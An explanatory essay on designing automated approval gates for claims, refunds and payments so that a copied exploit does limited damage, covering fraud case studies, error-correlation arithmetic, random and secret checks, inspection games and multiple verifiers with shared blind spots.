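# How to design automated approval gates so that one copied exploit does limited damage

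## Why one copied exploit is worse than many separate errors

An approval gate is an automated process that accepts or refuses submissions, where acceptance has a real effect. Insurers use gates to pay claims, shops use them to issue refunds, and software repositories use them to publish packages that strangers then install. The parts of a gate that judge a submission are called verifiers. A verifier can be a fixed rule, a statistical model, a database match, or sometimes a person who reviews the few cases the automated checks set aside. Operators like these gates because they are quick and cheap and because most submissions are honest.

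A gate can err by accepting a submission it should have refused (a wrongful approval) or by refusing or blocking one it should have accepted (a wrongful refusal). Operators usually express both as average rates, which describe the errors fairly if they are independent. The average is no longer a fair description when somebody finds a way to get a bad submission accepted and uses it across many submissions, which is called a replicated exploit. The resulting wrongful approvals are correlated, meaning that they occur together because they share a cause. The usual defences are checks that an applicant cannot predict, several verifiers with different weaknesses, limits on volume, automatic suspensions, delays before money is paid out, and later audits. How much damage each defence prevents, and with what drawbacks, depends on simple arithmetic about copies and time.

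### How an exploit spreads

Every exploit needs a blind spot, a set of bad submissions that a verifier reliably accepts. People find blind spots by accident or by learning how the process works. In *Zurich warns fraudsters are getting better at exploiting 'weak' spots* (McGee, 2026), Scott Clayton, head of claims fraud at the British arm of the insurer Zurich, warns that fraudsters know the claims process increasingly well.

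Someone who finds an exploit that works will use it again. A clerk who has seen nine identical claims may question the tenth, but a rule that evaluates each submission separately will accept every copy of a submission it has already accepted. Other people then hear about the exploit and submit copies of their own.

All of this happened to Housing Stabilization Services, a Minnesota programme that used money from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, to pay private providers who helped people with disabilities find and keep a home. According to the IRS (2025), the US tax agency, whose investigators worked on the case, the programme had low barriers to entry and required minimal records for payment. It was forecast to cost about $2.6 million a year, but it paid out more than $21 million in 2021, $42 million in 2022, $74 million in 2023, $104 million in 2024 (forty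 times the forecast) and $61 million in the first half of 2025. Many providers got the names of eligible people from places such as addiction treatment centres and billed for services they had exaggerated or never performed. Some of the growth may have come from honest demand, and the IRS release does not estimate the fraudulent share.

No single provider accounts for the total. Brilliant Minds Services was among the ten highest billers in the state in 2024, yet its claims over more than two and a half years came to only about $2.3 million. According to an explanation in FOX 9's *8 federally charged in massive Minnesota Housing Stabilization Services fraud scheme*, a local television report, the overload came from hundreds of companies that enrolled at about the same time, soon after the programme opened, and billed fraudulently, as had happened in one benefit programme after another. The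 IRS's *Six additional defendants charged, one defendant pleads guilty in ongoing fraud schemes* (2025) records that three months later prosecutors charged six more people over the housing programme and a state autism programme, and agents executed a search warrant over a third programme. Australia's GST refund fraud and the billing of US Medicare for catheters that patients never ordered followed a similar course.

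People seem to copy fraud from people they know. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program, a US program of pandemic loans to businesses. Zip codes with many suspicious loans had strong social connections to one another, and the fraud spread along those connections over time. Members of suspicious social media groups also had higher fraud rates. Socially connected zip codes frequently used the same online lenders, as you would expect if people told each other where to apply as well as how to commit the fraud.

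Someone can send copies of an exploit to several gates at once. ITWeb's *Veritas thwarts R100m in fraudulent insurance claims* describes how supposed relatives of one dead woman lodged funeral insurance claims of R50,000 each with four insurers between 26 August and 2 September. The woman had died in Mozambique years earlier, and somebody had registered her death again in South Africa. Each insurer saw a registered death, a family member and an ordinary amount. The insurers refused the claims after a platform that compares claims across companies linked them. This account comes from XTND, which sells the platform, but it clearly shows how copies can look normal when each is checked alone.

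### How generative AI makes copies cheaper

Faking the paperwork for a false claim takes work, and generative AI has reduced it. In the Minnesota charges, prosecutors alleged that the owner of one provider trained employees to write false service notes in case the state audited the company. Two men from Philadelphia used ChatGPT to write theirs. According to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026), they travelled to Minneapolis, signed up about 230 people at homeless shelters and subsidised housing, and took about $3.5 million between February 2022 and June 2025. The four men behind Brilliant Minds pleaded guilty in July 2026. The Justice Department's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud* describes a scheme involving thousands of claims for about 350 people and roughly $2.2 million over three years.

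In both cases, the men used ChatGPT to make records when insurers asked for supporting documents. The programme did not require service notes for payment, so nobody needed AI to get past the approval gate, but AI made the follow-up check easier to pass.

In fraudulent insurance claims, the fabricated item is often the submission itself. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that banks accept cheques, employers reimburse expenses and insurers pay for damage on the basis of images, which current models can fabricate. Rosanes, in *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*, describes a case from the insurer Allianz in which someone copied a picture of a van from a company's social media page, added an AI-generated crack to the bumper and claimed £1,000 for repairs that never happened. Admiral's *The White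 Lie Effect* includes AI-doctored or otherwise edited pictures, one of which shows a damaged car with a changed number plate, which allowed the claimant to claim twice. A search for repeated registration numbers would miss the second claim. Being able to vary a fake easily matters as much as being able to produce one easily, because many defences depend on noticing that two submissions are alike.

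The frequency of such claims is much less certain. TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* reported that Zurich UK had found 4,359 fraudulent claims worth £109.3 million in twelve months, and that fraudsters had used generative AI to fabricate evidence in one in five of them. Simms (2026), in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*, gives the same totals. The one-in-five figure is TechRadar's wording, and the article does not explain how Zurich recognised the AI-made evidence. An earlier annual tally on Zurich's own website was 4,049 false claims worth £94.79 million, so both figures have since grown moderately, the count by about 8% and the value by about 15%. Aviva (2026) also reports a growing number of motor claims with AI-generated accident scenes and damage, but gives no count.

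Some evidence points the other way. RecentlyHeard quotes the health company UPMC and Pennsylvania's Medicaid agency as saying they have not seen a significant number of AI-generated fraud attempts. But low counts are hard to interpret because insurers count only the fakes they recognise. In a survey for Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud*, 32% of insurers were very confident they could identify a deepfake. Verisk supplies the insurance industry and has an interest in the answer.

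### What an average error rate hides

Suppose a gate grants 1,000,000 approvals a year and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongful. The expected number of wrongful approvals is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. The count will be between 900 and 1,100 in nearly every year, so the operator can budget for it.

Now suppose a different gate makes no independent errors, but each year there is a 10% chance that someone finds one exploit and uses it 10,000 times. The expected number of bad approvals per year is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, as before, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 3,000, about 95 times as large. The chance of ten years in a row without an error is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so an operator may well run this gate for a decade and conclude that it is the better one. In a bad year, it lets through ten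 times as many bad submissions as the ordinary gate.

Very little correlation is needed to produce this. For *n* approvals with error rate *p* and average pairwise correlation *ρ*, the variance of the total number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. The second gate's figures give a *ρ* of about 0.009. Comparing approvals two at a time would show almost no connection between them, but across a million approvals this correlation accounts for nearly all of the risk.

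Testing the gate on past submissions before launch does not remove the problem, because nobody has sent the exploit yet. The correlation may also extend beyond one company. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), an article on a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, notes that many AI systems share the same language models, training data and cloud infrastructure. A weakness in a shared model could therefore be exploited at several insurers at once. Allianz describes this as a feature of the risk but gives no figure for how often it has happened.

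### An invented gate and its loss

In an invented example, a gate approves 10,000 honest requests a day. Someone discovers an exploit and submits it 500 times a day, at $1,000 a time, and the gate accepts every copy. Nobody inside the organisation notices, and a tip from outside ends the exploit after 60 days. The stopping time is the time from an exploit's first use until the gate no longer accepts it.

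| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest approvals per day | | 10,000 |
| Copies of the exploit per day | *k* | 500 |
| Chance that a copy passes | *p* | 1 |
| Stopping time | *T* | 60 days |
| Value of each copy | *v* | $1,000 |
| Amount recovered afterwards | *R* | $0 |

The loss is the number of copies per day, times the chance of passing, times the stopping time, times the value of each, less whatever the operator recovers:

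Loss = *k* × *p* × *T* × *v* − *R*

For the invented gate, the loss is 500 × 1 × 60 × $1,000 = $30 million, from 30,000 wrongful approvals. The copies make up less than 5% of each day's approvals, so anyone who watches only the daily total could mistake the increase for ordinary variation.

Sixty days is a plausible assumption, since the two Minnesota schemes that ended in guilty pleas ran for about three years and more than three years. Assuming zero recovery is pessimistic, but perhaps not by much. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government announced charges against 455 people over more than $6.5 billion in alleged health care fraud. Lowenstein's *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown Highlights Shift Toward AI-Assisted Investigative Techniques*, a law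 firm's summary, adds that the government seized over $182 million in cash and other assets, or 2.8% of the alleged total. This percentage isn't a true recovery rate, because courts may order more repayment later and the alleged total can include claims that nobody paid. It still suggests that withholding a payment is much easier than recovering it.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that the number of copies per day stays constant, because exploits spread. If the invented exploit started at 500 copies a day and that number doubled every 20 days, the gate would grant about 100,000 wrongful approvals in 60 days instead of 30,000, more than half of them in the last 20 days. Assuming a fixed 500 makes defences easier to compare but understates the benefit of stopping an exploit early.

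### How soon a copy comes to light

Every copy of an exploit gives the operator another chance to catch it. Let the catch probability *c* be the chance that the operator recognises a given use of the exploit as wrongful. If each copy is caught or missed independently of the others, the first catch comes on average at copy 1/*c*, and the chance that *n* copies all escape is (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

With *c* = 0.008, it takes an average of 1/0.008 = 125 copies to get the first catch. At 500 copies a day, the invented gate receives that many in six hours, and they cost $125,000. The chance that all 500 copies in a day escape detection is 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the check will almost certainly catch the exploit on its first day even though it misses more than 99 copies in 100. Half the time the first catch comes within 87 copies, but in about 37% of cases the first 125 all get through.

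By the same formula, a cautious exploiter who stops after 50 copies has a 67% chance of getting all of them through undetected and taking $50,000. A low probability of catching each copy therefore does little against exploiters who stop early, but it is well suited to limiting very large losses because it works against those who keep going.

Catching one copy also does not stop the exploit. The operator still has to recognize that the submission is part of a pattern, work out what the copies have in common and close the gap. In the South African funeral case, XTND's investigation took up to 14 days from the first flag. If the hypothetical gate kept approving copies for 14 days after the first catch, it would grant another 7,000 wrongful approvals worth $7 million, compared with the $125,000 lost before the catch.

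The assumption of independence needs the most care, because an average catch probability can mislead just as an average error rate can. Suppose the catch probability is 0.016 for half of all exploits and zero for the other half, because the check has the same blind spot as the gate. The average is still 0.008, but the chance that 500 copies all escape is now slightly over 50% instead of 1.8%, since exploits in the second half are never caught, however many times they are copied.

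### What protection can change, and what it costs

Some protections, such as unpredictable checks and additional verifiers, lower the chance that the exploit works, which is *p* in the loss formula. If half of the copies failed, the invented gate would lose $15 million. But an exploiter whose submission is refused can alter it and try again, and generative AI has made this easy.

Other protections shorten the stopping time. Random audits find bad approvals after the fact, and a circuit breaker automatically suspends a group of approvals when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Cutting the stopping time from 60 days to six would reduce the loss to $3 million. These protections depend on a signal reaching the operator or the mechanism in time.

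A cap on volume or value limits the loss even if nobody notices the fraud. If the invented gate could pay only 100 of the copies each day, it would lose $6 million in 60 days. The cap must apply to a class of submissions that includes the copies and is defined by a common trait, such as the payee or the supplier. An exploiter who can change that trait can escape the class. A hold, which is a set delay between approval and payment, keeps recently approved money from being paid out, but saves it only if someone catches the exploit before the hold expires.

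These protections delay honest applicants, wrongly refuse some of them, and give the operator more review work. At the invented gate, a one-day hold on everything would delay 10,000 honest applicants every day. A filter that wrongly refused 1% of them would turn away 100 people a day, or 36,500 a year, even in years with no exploit. Review takes a lot of work because most cases that look suspicious turn out not to be fraud. XTND told ITWeb that it had assessed more than 150,000 claims in 2026 and flagged over 10,000 for further investigation. Only about one in five of the claims it investigated was fraudulent.

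These costs recur and exploits are occasional, so the expected loss from exploits sets a rough ceiling on what protection is worth. If the $30 million exploit happened in one year out of ten, the expected loss would be $3 million a year, or about 82 cents for each of the 3.65 million honest approvals. An operator who could not survive a single $30 million loss would reasonably pay more.

Going without protection can impose the same burdens later and all at once. In FOX 9's *'Fraud tourists' plead guilty to Minnesota Medicaid scheme*, the state's Department of Human Services said it suspended payments to the two Philadelphia men's companies in summer 2025, more than three years after their scheme began. The state then ended the housing programme, so people with disabilities who were entitled to its help lost it too.

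## Random checks and secret checks before approval

An operator can make an approval gate harder to exploit by making its checks harder to predict. With a random check, applicants may know every test the gate could apply, but not which ones it will apply to their submission. With a secret check, applicants do not know that the test exists or how the operator scores it, even if the gate applies it to everybody. A shop uses random checks if it publishes ten grounds for refusing a refund and tests each request against two of them, chosen at random. If it also has an undisclosed rule of refusing requests from devices with a history of refund fraud, that rule is a secret check.

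When random checks are drawn from a public pool, leaks are not a concern as long as nobody can predict the draw. A secret check works at full strength until somebody learns how it works, after which it does little to stop anyone who knows.

### Drawing two checks out of ten

Suppose the invented gate, which lost $30 million to 30,000 copies of one exploit, now has a pool of ten checks and applies two of them, drawn at random, to each submission. The exploit beats eight of the ten. A copy passes only if both checks come from those eight. There are 45 ways to draw two checks from ten and 28 ways to draw two from eight, so the chance of passing is

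*p* = 28/45 ≈ 0.62

About 18,700 of the 30,000 copies still pass, and the loss falls to $18.7 million.

Even that saving depends on refused copies staying refused. If the exploiter can resubmit for free and the gate draws two new checks each time, 86% of copies pass within two tries and 99% within five. The average copy needs 1.6 tries, and the loss rises back to almost $30 million. The operator could keep the same two checks for a resubmitted claim, but would then have to recognise it when it is submitted under another name.

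The loss is much smaller if a failure raises an alarm. By the first-catch formula, the first failure comes on average at the third copy or sooner, or within minutes at 500 copies a day. If that failure starts an inquiry that closes the hole in five days, the gate receives about 2,500 more copies and approves roughly 1,560, for a loss of $1.56 million. If every copy had passed during those five days, the loss would have been $2.5 million. The refusals therefore save less than $1 million, while stopping the exploit sooner saves $27.5 million.

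| Checks drawn per submission | Chance that a copy passes | Wrongful approvals in 60 days, no alarm | Wrongful approvals if the first failure leads to a fix in 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 62% | 18,700 | 1,560 |
| 3 | 47% | 14,000 | 1,170 |
| 5 | 22% | 6,670 | 560 |
| 9 or 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

One check with an alarm works better than five without one. But random selection doesn't help if the exploit beats all ten checks, because every copy then passes whichever checks the gate draws, and with no failures, no alarm sounds.

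Operators may prefer to run two checks per submission because that takes a fifth of the work of running ten. However, honest applicants sometimes fail a check by mistake. If they fail 0.1% of checks, about 20 of the gate's 10,000 honest applicants fail each day, and the 189 daily failures that the exploit causes would stand out. If they fail 1% of checks, about 199 honest applicants fail each day, and the operator could not treat the first copy that fails as an alarm because it would look like an ordinary failure. The $1.56 million figure is based on checks that honest people almost never fail.

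### Inspections that nobody can time

Game theorists have studied random checking since the Cold War using the inspection game. In this game, an inspector has too few inspections to cover every period, and an inspectee gains by breaking the rules in an uninspected period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of a game by Melvin Dresher, in which the inspectee can count the inspector's visits. An inspector who is present during a violation always catches it, and the game ends. If he is absent, the inspectee keeps the reward and the inspector normally never learns of the violation.

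The smallest case has two days and one inspection, and the penalty for getting caught equals the reward for a successful violation. An inspector who always comes on the same day achieves nothing, because the inspectee can violate on the other day. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. Violating on day one then earns the inspectee an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the reward. Waiting earns the same, because there is a 1/3 chance that the inspector has already used the only visit and left the second day free. The probability is below one half because an inspectee who sees an early visit knows that day two is safe.

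With *n* periods left, *m* inspections left and a penalty of *b* times the reward, the inspector should inspect now with probability

*s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*), where *s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m* − *i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *m*

and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. The number of past violations does not appear in the formula. This is convenient for a gate, whose operator rarely knows how many wrongful approvals there have been.

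How much an inspectee can expect to gain from a violation depends heavily on the penalty. With ten periods, two inspections and one planned violation, an inspectee who faces no penalty can expect to keep 80% of the reward, which is the share of periods without an inspection. With a penalty equal to the reward he can expect 64%, and with a penalty nine times the reward, 17%. A fraudster who loses only a throwaway account when the gate refuses him is in the no-penalty case.

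Von Stengel also shows that the inspector does better by committing to the random schedule in advance, because the inspectee then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. To make this commitment believable, an operator has to show that it chose at random. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012) describes a way to do this, using airport searches as an example. Each morning the security agency commits to a secret number, and officials then roll dice in public to produce another. The sum of the two is the day's key, and a fixed function of the key and a traveller's name decides who gets searched. In the evening the agency reveals its secret number, so anyone can recompute the day's decisions. This method prevents travellers from predicting searches and officials from choosing whom to search. Someone who leaves the queue and returns under the same name gets the same result,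 so resubmitting doesn't help where names are hard to change.

Two field trials suggest that unpredictable checks deter violations better than predictable ones. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. In *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), government inspectors visited some groups of markets on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one, and shoppers were sent to try to buy the fish. Compared with no visits, unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) compared drink-driving checkpoints in India that police moved among three locations with checkpoints that stayed at the best one. The moving checkpoints cut night-time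 accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while the fixed ones had no significant effect.

The Chilean vendors also adapted. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the price board, and others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, an excuse that inspectors often accepted. Better timing does not remove these blind spots. Sales fell by 16 points in markets with fewer visits and by 7 in those with frequent visits. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think frequent visits taught vendors such tricks sooner, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. People in both trials faced an official in person and could be fined or arrested, so unpredictability probably deters anonymous applicants less.

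### When applicants adapt to the rule

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. In the standard model, set out by Moritz Hardt and colleagues in 2016, an operator publishes a rule, and applicants then change the facts the rule uses whenever acceptance is worth more to them than the effort and expense of the change. The operator wants the rule that makes the fewest errors after applicants have adapted.

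In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) study an operator who publishes a set of rules with a probability for each, then draws a new rule for every applicant. They prove that the best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, since a random rule may put all its probability on a single fixed rule. It is strictly better when the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are at least two equally good fixed rules that applicants cannot game with the same alteration. An applicant then has to guess which rule to prepare for, or decide that the attempt isn't worth it.

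The proof assumes that a rule makes the most errors when applicants tailor their submissions to it. That is reasonable for fraudsters, but honest applicants sometimes have to adjust too, for example by paying down a credit card before asking for a loan, and they may be refused if they adjust to the wrong rule. It is safest to expect the strict advantage where only bad applicants adapt. The model also allows each applicant only one attempt, so it leaves out the free resubmission that removed most of the benefit at the invented gate.

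*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that random rules can remove the incentive to cheat when the rule judges a single number. In one example, applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and deserve acceptance from 50 upwards, and raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A fixed pass mark of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because reaching it is worthwhile only for people who really score 50 or more. However, honest applicants on 50 and 51 have to raise their scores to pass. Suppose instead that the chance of acceptance is zero at 48, one third at 49, two thirds at 50 and certain at 51. Now nobody gains by altering a score, because no extra point adds more than it costs. But the gate wrongly refuses a third of the people on 50 and wrongly accepts a third of those on 49.

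Making the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score deters cheating only while each attempt takes effort, and a copied exploit takes almost none after its first use. If copying reduced the effort of gaining a point to 1/300 of the value of acceptance, the rise would have to be spread across 300 points to remove the incentive to cheat, but the scale has only 100.

Braverman and Garg raise two practical objections. First, the law may require that identical applicants get identical outcomes. Second, once nobody cheats, the operator would sort people more accurately with a plain pass mark of 50, so applicants have reason to expect the operator to switch and start cheating again. They suggest that it may be easier to commit to using noisier information, for instance by restricting what the operator is allowed to see.

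### What each answer gives away

An applicant learns something about a gate's rules each time it accepts or refuses a submission. Suppose the invented gate requires stronger proof for refunds above a secret whole-dollar limit between $1 and $1,024. An exploiter asks for $512 without the proof. If the gate pays, the limit is at least $512, and if it refuses, the limit is lower. Each result halves the remaining possibilities, so ten submissions are enough to find the exact limit. If the limit is $700, the exploiter then sends 500 copies a day at that amount and takes $21 million in 60 days. A published limit of $700 would have allowed the same loss, so secrecy only delayed the exploiter by ten submissions.

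Statisticians face a similar leak when they reuse a holdout, which is data set aside to test whether a model works on cases it has not seen. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with records whose labels were random, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time on new records. A simulated analyst checked 10,000 attributes against the holdout, kept 500 that seemed to predict the label there, and built a model from them. The model was 63% accurate on the holdout. It had learned only chance patterns in that data set, much as a prober can learn to satisfy a gate's checks without a valid claim.

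Their remedy, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a query, such as the accuracy of a new model.
2. Thresholdout calculates the answer on the training data, which the analyst can already see, and on the holdout.
3. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training answer, and the analyst learns only that they agree.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
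5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A holdout of *n* records can accurately answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with *n*, provided that fewer than about *n*² of them overfit (look good only on the training data). *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats this quadratic limit as a weakness. In practice the limit is much lower than *n*² suggests. For 10,000 records, 1,100 queries, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound covers only about 20 overfitting queries, even ignoring constant factors.

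SparseValidate, a simpler method in the same paper, is closer to an approval gate because it answers only yes or no. It stops answering once it has given the rarer answer a fixed number of times. Its guarantee comes from counting the sequences of answers an analyst could have seen. With 1,000 queries and at most three of the rarer answer, there are about 167 million possible sequences. Using earlier answers to choose the next query can therefore raise the chance of a misleading result by a factor of up to 167 million, so the guarantee is useful only if that chance was tiny to begin with.

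*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) is about machine learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their score on hidden data. The paper first shows that a team can cheat by submitting random guesses, keeping those that happen to score above 50%, and combining them by majority vote. The combination scores well on the hidden data even though every guess was random. After *k* submissions against *n* hidden records, this inflates the score by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*).

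Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 allows only about a hundred improvements, which restricts how much a team can learn. Teams can still submit as often as they like, but the mechanism's worst-case error grows only in proportion to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. Going from 100 submissions to 4,000 multiplies an ordinary scoreboard's error under attack by 6.3 and the Ladder's bound by about 1.2. Honest teams lose little, since the ranking hardly changed when Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest.

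These results are harder to apply to a gate for two reasons. First, if each team has its own Ladder, somebody with many accounts gets many sets of answers, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt describe a version that avoids this problem by using one Ladder for each place in the ranking, but a gate that pays individual claims has no ranking. Second, the hidden data must be right. These methods stop people from assembling an exploit out of many small hints, but they don't protect against somebody who finds a real blind spot at the first attempt, because the gate then pays the claim.

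### The secret scores of the US tax authority

The IRS has used a secret check for decades. A computer gives each income tax return a score, called DIF (for Discriminant Function), which helps the agency decide which returns to examine. *4.2.5 Disclosure of Official Information*, part of the IRS staff manual, defines the technique, but the agency keeps the scores and the formula confidential.

The IRS gave its reason in *Wilder v. Commissioner*, a 1985 case in which a taxpayer asked for documents that contained his score. It argued that taxpayers who saw their scores might work out the system and then file fraudulent returns that fell within the range it would not examine. A lawyer at the IRS (2019) advised a colleague that, under a federal statute, no law requires the agency to disclose its standards for selecting returns, and that a DIF score counts as such a standard.

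Secrecy works unusually well for tax returns because a taxpayer files once a year and learns at most whether the IRS examined that return, often long after filing. A secret that takes ten tries to find by repeated halving, as at the invented gate, would take one taxpayer ten years to find, though a preparer with thousands of clients could learn faster. An attacker can learn more in an hour from a refund gate that answers within seconds than any one household learns from the IRS in a lifetime.

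Keeping the score secret does not make it good at selecting returns. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an internal watchdog, reviewed 1,142 examined returns that reported losses of $100,000 or more. The examinations had produced an average of $53,183 in additional assessments. TIGTA noted that special projects on such returns had been more productive than DIF selection, yet the division responsible still used DIF to choose most of its cases. The IRS now also uses AI models for selection, and TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) calls for better ways to evaluate them. TIGTA could find these weaknesses because it has access to confidential material that outsiders cannot see. None of these documents measures how much fraud the secrecy prevents.

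### The case against secrecy

Critics of secret checks argue that secrets get out. Employees and contractors know the rules and can sell them, and applicants can compare results. In Germany, volunteers collected credit records from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. An operator can rotate its checks so that each leak is useful only for a limited time. Suppose the invented gate replaces its secret check every ten days, and each new check stops the exploit until exploiters learn to beat it. If learning takes eight days, copies pass on two days in ten and the 60-day loss is $6 million. If it takes three days, the loss is $21 million. The operator therefore has to replace checks faster than exploiters learn to beat them, which requires a steady supply of new checks that work.

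Delaying decisions also helps, up to a point. If the gate with the secret refund limit released decisions once a week, ten probes in sequence would take ten weeks, longer than the whole exploit lasted. But an exploiter with 31 accounts could test 31 amounts each week and find the limit in two weeks. The delay would also make 10,000 honest applicants a day wait up to a week for an answer.

Another premise is that honest people cannot meet a standard they cannot see, or correct a mistake they do not know about. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence. It defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when applicants have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. When this difference is positive, the operator makes more errors by hiding the rule. This can happen because the operator sets a demanding standard, expecting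 good applicants to adjust to it, and those who guess wrong fall short.

An experiment on secret rules used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who inferred the rule from other people's results. When applicants had seen only a few results, secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. With 4,096 results each, it still lowered accuracy by about four. When applicants had little information, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under an open rule. Some of them would have passed without changing their applications, but they misread the rule and made changes that led to a refusal. People with few contacts on the site did worst. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) cites related work in which unequal access to past decisions leads to unfair outcomes between groups.

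Ghalme and colleagues' proof that secrecy increases errors applies only when the share of applicants whose outcome it changes is more than twice the error rate of the operator's open rule. All of those applicants go from acceptance to refusal. Secrecy therefore reduces accuracy if most of them deserved acceptance and improves it if most were fraudsters, and the paper includes cases where it improves accuracy. The proof also assumes that the operator designs its rule for informed applicants and then hides it. Lenders come close to this, since borrowers routinely adjust their finances to qualify. At a refund gate, most honest customers send the receipt they have, so a secret check for forged receipts should mislead few of them. It may still refuse some by mistake, and they will not know what to dispute.

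The law may entitle people to reasons for a refusal. Stating the exact test and the score needed gives an exploiter much more than the one bit of information in a bare refusal, but a bare refusal may be unlawful. The rules on tax records show a possible compromise. In a review that Tax Notes reproduces, TIGTA found that staff had properly withheld a DIF score from someone who requested it, but should have released the accompanying reason code. An operator could tell a refused applicant that the receipt did not match the shop's records without revealing which fields it compared or how close a match it required. An honest customer would then have something to correct, and an exploiter who varies one field at a time would need more attempts, though each reply would still narrow the search.

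## Several verifiers that fail in different ways

Drawing checks at random does not help if an exploit beats every check in the pool, so operators also try to combine verifiers with different weaknesses. Suppose each of three verifiers accepts 5% of bad submissions, and the gate approves a submission only when all three accept it. The chance that a bad submission passes appears to be 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000, compared with one in 20 with a single verifier.

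Multiplying the rates like this is correct only if the verifiers' errors are independent, so that a bad submission that passes one is no more likely than other bad submissions to pass the next. It also assumes that bad submissions arrive by chance, when an exploiter looks for the ones that pass.

### Why error rates do not simply multiply

Some bad submissions are harder to recognise than others. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that one verifier accepts the bad submission *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that another does. If the two judge *x* without influencing each other, both accept it with probability *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*). Averaged over all bad submissions, this gives

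P(both accept) = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive when submissions that are hard for one verifier tend to be hard for the other. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it, and argues that models with similar training tend to miss the same flaws. For three verifiers, one can use the formula twice, the second time treating the first two as a single verifier that accepts only when both accept.

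Suppose the three verifiers share a blind spot that covers 2% of bad submissions, and make the rest of their errors independently. Each still errs 5% of the time, so outside the blind spot each accepts 3/98, or about 3.06%, of bad submissions. The chance that all three accept is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306³ ≈ 0.02003

This is 2.0%, or 160 times the naive figure. Almost all of it comes from the blind spot, so adding more verifiers with the same blind spot would hardly reduce it.

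An exploiter can keep trying new designs for a bad submission until one passes. If each design has a 2% chance of falling in the verifiers' shared blind spot, this takes 50 designs on average, instead of the 8,000 it would take if the verifiers failed independently. Every copy of the successful design will then pass too.

The exploit at the invented gate is already known to fool one verifier. If the operator adds two more, the chance that the exploit fools them too is 2.003/5, or about 40%, compared with 0.25% if the verifiers' errors were independent. If it fools all three, the gate still grants all 30,000 wrongful approvals and the operator loses $30 million. Otherwise the gate grants none, provided that each verifier treats every copy alike. The extra verifiers lower the expected loss to $12 million by making the $30 million loss less likely, but they don't make that loss any smaller when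 it happens.

### Programs written separately

Engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

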